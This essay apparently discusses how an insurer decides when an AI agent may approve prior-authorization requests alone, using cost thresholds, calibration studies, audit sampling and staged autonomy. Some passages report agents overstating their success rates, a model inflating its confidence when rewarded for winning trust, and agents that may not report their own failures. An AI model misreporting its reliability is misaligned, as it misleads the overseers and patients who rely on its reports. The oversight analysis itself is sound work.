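If an insurer knew the probability p that the agent was wrong in each case, it could have a person review a case whenever p exceeds c ÷ (r × H), where c is the cost of a review, r is the share of errors that review corrects, and H is the cost of the mistake. If a review costs $60 and corrects 65% of errors, the limit for a $20,000 mistake is about 0.46%, so the agent should act alone only if it is more than 99.5% likely to be right. For a $500 mistake the limit is about 18%, so no single cut-off suits both. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same kind of threshold for a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

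The easiest estimate to get is the confidence the agent states with its answer. This can be used to decide which cases need a person only if the agent is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right in 95% of the cases where it states 95% confidence. Many agents are poorly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks predicted a 77% success rate.

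A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close to correct on average but far off for particular kinds of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates from how readily they passed decisions to a human. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the average estimate was 80% and the actual accuracy was 78%. But the estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one group of online comments. An organization that relied on the average would send people loan cases the model could handle and let the model decide comments it often got wrong.

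Missing evidence causes more trouble for an insurer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 stated 81% confidence on average and was right 83% of the time. When the researchers replaced each right answer with the option "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, though it stated lower confidence than before. Removing an answer from a list isn't quite the same as removing a test result from a file. But prior authorization files often lack something, so an insurer should test its agent on incomplete files as well as complete ones.

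Incentives can also inflate a model's stated confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) compared a model's ordinary answers to mathematics questions with its answers in a game that rewarded it for winning the user's trust. When the model stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time in the ordinary setting and 74.0% of the time in the game. A vendor could unintentionally produce a similar effect by training an agent to settle as many cases as possible without human review.

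The population used for testing also matters. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight fairly small models on brain scans. On scans from tumour patients, no confidence cut-off brought any model's error rate down to 5%. On scans from healthy volunteers, one model met that limit without referring anything, but it missed more than half of the images that showed a tumour or the effects of its treatment. An insurer could be misled in the same way if it tested its agent only on requests that should be approved, because an agent that approved everything would score perfectly.

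Stated confidence can still help rank cases. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found it useful for ranking, but not as a probability until someone has adjusted it against real outcomes. An insurer can also estimate reliability from other evidence. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) derive confidence from clinicians' past rulings and send the cases with the least support to a person.

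*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete procedure for deciding when a small diagnostic agent may act alone. The agent's model rates whether the history, tests and scans are enough to support a diagnosis, without seeing the diagnosis and reasoning it gave earlier. The researchers used a local sample to set a cut-off that accepts about half the cases. The agent may act alone only if they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are right.

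The procedure accepted the model's diagnosis in half of 551 acute cases, and 98.9% of those diagnoses were correct. For abdominal pain, accuracy was 96.7%, which was too close to the limit, so the procedure switched to a stricter check that required agreement between five separate runs. When scans were missing or cases came from many specialties, it sent every case to clinicians. Repeating the run did not help when evidence was missing, because the model tended to reach the same wrong diagnosis each time.

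Referring a case to a person doesn't guarantee the right decision. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. An insurer could test whether its reviewers do better when they don't know why a file reached them.

### Groups that an average hides

Suppose an agent decides 10,000 requests and gets 100 (1%) wrong. Of the 9,600 requests that concern common conditions, it gets 48 (0.5%) wrong. Of the 400 that concern rare diseases, it gets 52 (13%) wrong. If reviewers catch 65% of errors and each error causes $20,000 of harm, reviewing a common case prevents $65 of harm on average, barely more than the $60 the review costs, while reviewing a rare case prevents $1,690.

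Lonkar proves that any weighted average can rank a system higher even though it does worse on something critical, because good results elsewhere offset the failure. The remedy is to set a separate maximum error rate for each critical group or type of error, and to refuse automation wherever the agent exceeds that rate, regardless of its overall score.

A confidence cut-off is most likely to harm groups about whom there is little data. MACPAC cites research showing that AI models misdiagnose Medicaid patients and people from racial minorities more often when the training data don't represent them. A state official also told the commission that people on Medicaid may have fewer electronic records. If an agent is overconfident about these patients, the cut-off will keep their cases away from reviewers.

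### What a clean audit proves

Once an agent settles cases alone, someone has to check a random sample of them. The agent may still make errors even if the sample contains none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n error-free cases an auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. After 60 error-free cases, the limit is 5%. Showing that fewer than 1 case in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 error-free cases, or 2,995 by Lonkar's exact formula. If the auditor finds one error in 3,000 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

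The cost test determines how many cases an insurer needs to check. For the $20,000 mistake, review costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 0.46%, and showing that the rate is that low takes about 650 cases with no errors. For the $500 mistake, about 15 are enough. A bank whose software wrongly closes one alert in 900 would find no mistakes more than a third of the time if it sampled 900 closed alerts.

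These figures assume that the cases are independent, and Lonkar warns that documents from one source often are not. If 3,000 requests come from 100 clinics and each clinic makes its own habitual mistakes, the sample may be only as informative as 800 unrelated cases. Auditors may also miss errors. If they overlook one in five, showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,750 apparently clean cases. Like reviewers, auditors should judge each file without seeing the agent's decision.

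Small groups of requests need their own samples. A random sample of 100 of the 10,000 requests would include about four for rare diseases, and more than half the time the agent would have decided all four correctly. An insurer that sampled 60 rare-disease requests separately would almost certainly find errors.

An audit also has to include cases that no software flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated using AI to flag mistakes in US food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review. The AI could not detect some types of error at all, however well it detected the others.

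### Giving an agent more freedom, and taking it back

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with little freedom and gets more only as evidence builds that it is reliable. People match the oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action, so the same agent may approve a walking frame on its own but need a person's signature for an operation. An insurer might use three stages for a service where a wrong decision causes $20,000 of harm.

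| Stage | What the agent may do | What people check | Evidence needed for more freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Propose decisions that staff do not see | Every proposal, against the staff's own decision | An error rate low enough for reviewed use to beat staff working alone |
| Confirmation | Propose decisions that take effect once a person agrees | Every case, with planted errors to measure r | About 650 random cases with no errors, and a separate result for each vulnerable group |
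| Sampling | Approve alone within set limits | A random sample every month, and every complaint | Continued clean samples |

Utah's prescription pilots follow a similar pattern. Withdrawing an agent's freedom is harder than granting it. Past results apply only to the system and cases that produced them, so an agent should automatically go back to needing a person's confirmation when the model, policy or caseload changes, without waiting for a committee to meet.

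A new model may hand over different cases to a person even if it is just as accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated that GPT-5-mini was as likely to hand a decision over as to act on it when its accuracy was about 53%. For GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, the figure was 91%. After changing models, the insurer can rerun the files its auditors have already judged and examine only the new mistakes, which takes little time.

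That shortcut fails when the coverage policy changes, because some of the old answers are no longer right. Clinicians have to judge the affected files again before the insurer can use them. If the caseload changes, for instance when the insurer takes on a Medicaid contract, the old answers are still right, but the insurer needs a fresh sample because the old files no longer represent its patients.

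The insurer should also give the agent less freedom after bad results, such as an error rate above the limit in any group or a jump in successful appeals. The warning must come from outside the agent, since an agent that has gone wrong may not report it. The insurer also needs enough staff to take the work back, and if it has dismissed its reviewers, it will be reluctant to restrict the agent. If an agent approves 600 requests a week and each review takes 20 minutes, having people confirm each approval again adds 200 hours of work a week.

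### Decisions owed to a person

One objection is that some decisions should have a human judge regardless of the trade-offs. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes keeping a clinician in charge of high-stakes diagnosis as an ethical commitment, and cites the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans". A patient about to lose her nursing care may want someone who can listen to her, depart from a rule that produces an absurd result, and answer for the decision afterwards, and a lower error rate does not give her any of these.

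The cost test can't refute this, because it counts only the outcomes of decisions. But an insurer can first exclude such decisions from the test, then apply it to the rest. Johnson and Naimi propose a similar exclusion for organisations that build software with agents, listing nine areas that people should not delegate, including legal, privacy, employment and ethical decisions.

However, the principle could lead to more wrongful refusals if agents are more accurate than people. If agents wrongly refused 1% of some group of patients and human reviewers wrongly refused 3%, having people decide 1,000 cases would result in 20 more wrongful refusals. This example is hypothetical, but one person told MACPAC that AI might eventually make faster and more accurate decisions than clinicians. Some patients would surely prefer the more accurate decision, as long as they could ask a person to reconsider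 it.

The principle also requires more than many current reviews provide. If a patient is owed a human judgment, a physician who signs off after ten seconds hasn't given her one. The principle is much less persuasive for approvals, because few people feel wronged when software approves their scan. It is most persuasive when a decision takes away care that someone already depends on, or when a bank reports a customer to the authorities. In those cases a person should decide even if the agent has a better record, and the organisation should pay for the time a real judgment takes.

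### One prior authorization workflow, divided

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for treatment after knee and hip operations. Its agent may approve a request or refer it to a person, but may never refuse it. The same limit applies to the tools of the states and insurers that told MACPAC they let software make decisions. The reviewers' roles follow the insurer workflow in *CHI-Bench* (2026), the simulated office where Johnson and Naimi tested their agents. In that workflow, a nurse can approve a request, ask for more information or pass it to a physician, who can call the doctor who made the request.

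| | Automatic | Reviewed | Human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Complete files that meet written criteria for low-risk care, such as a first course of physiotherapy or a walking frame | Contradictory or incomplete records, invasive procedures, and patients from groups in which the agent is untested | Every refusal or reduction on medical grounds, and any decision on ending care the patient already receives |
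| What the agent does | Approves, or asks the clinic for a missing document | Finds the relevant pages and lists which criteria they appear to meet | Fetches the documents the physician asks for, with no recommendation |
| Who decides | The agent | A nurse, who can approve but not refuse | A physician with expertise in the condition |
| Check | Random sample of approvals | Planted errors and a daily limit on files | A second physician reads a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed |

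The agent approves 600 requests. A wrongful approval of physiotherapy wastes perhaps $600. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who caught 65% of the errors would save less than $8 per case, far below the $60 cost of the review. Auditors read 60 of the approvals. If all 60 are right, the error rate is probably below 5%. Reviewing every such request would save more than it costs only if the error rate were above about 15%.

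A nurse gets 320 requests, approves 200 and passes the other 120 to a physician. The 320 include requests for another operation. The agent may be just as accurate on these, but an unnecessary operation can injure the patient. If that harm is valued at $20,000, the same 2% error rate justifies a review.

The other 80 requests are to extend care the patient already receives, so they go straight to the physician. The physician reviews 200 requests in all, approving 80 and refusing or reducing 120. Each nurse review or audit takes 20 minutes and each physician review takes 30, for a total of about 227 hours. If a nurse had read all 1,000 requests first, the work would have taken about 433 hours.

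A patient can move between these groups as her condition changes. The agent approves her first twelve physiotherapy sessions within seconds. When she develops an infection and her surgeon requests a second operation, a nurse reads the surgeon's notes and the laboratory results. If she later needs more time in a rehabilitation facility, a physician decides, after phoning her therapist if nobody has tested her walking that week.
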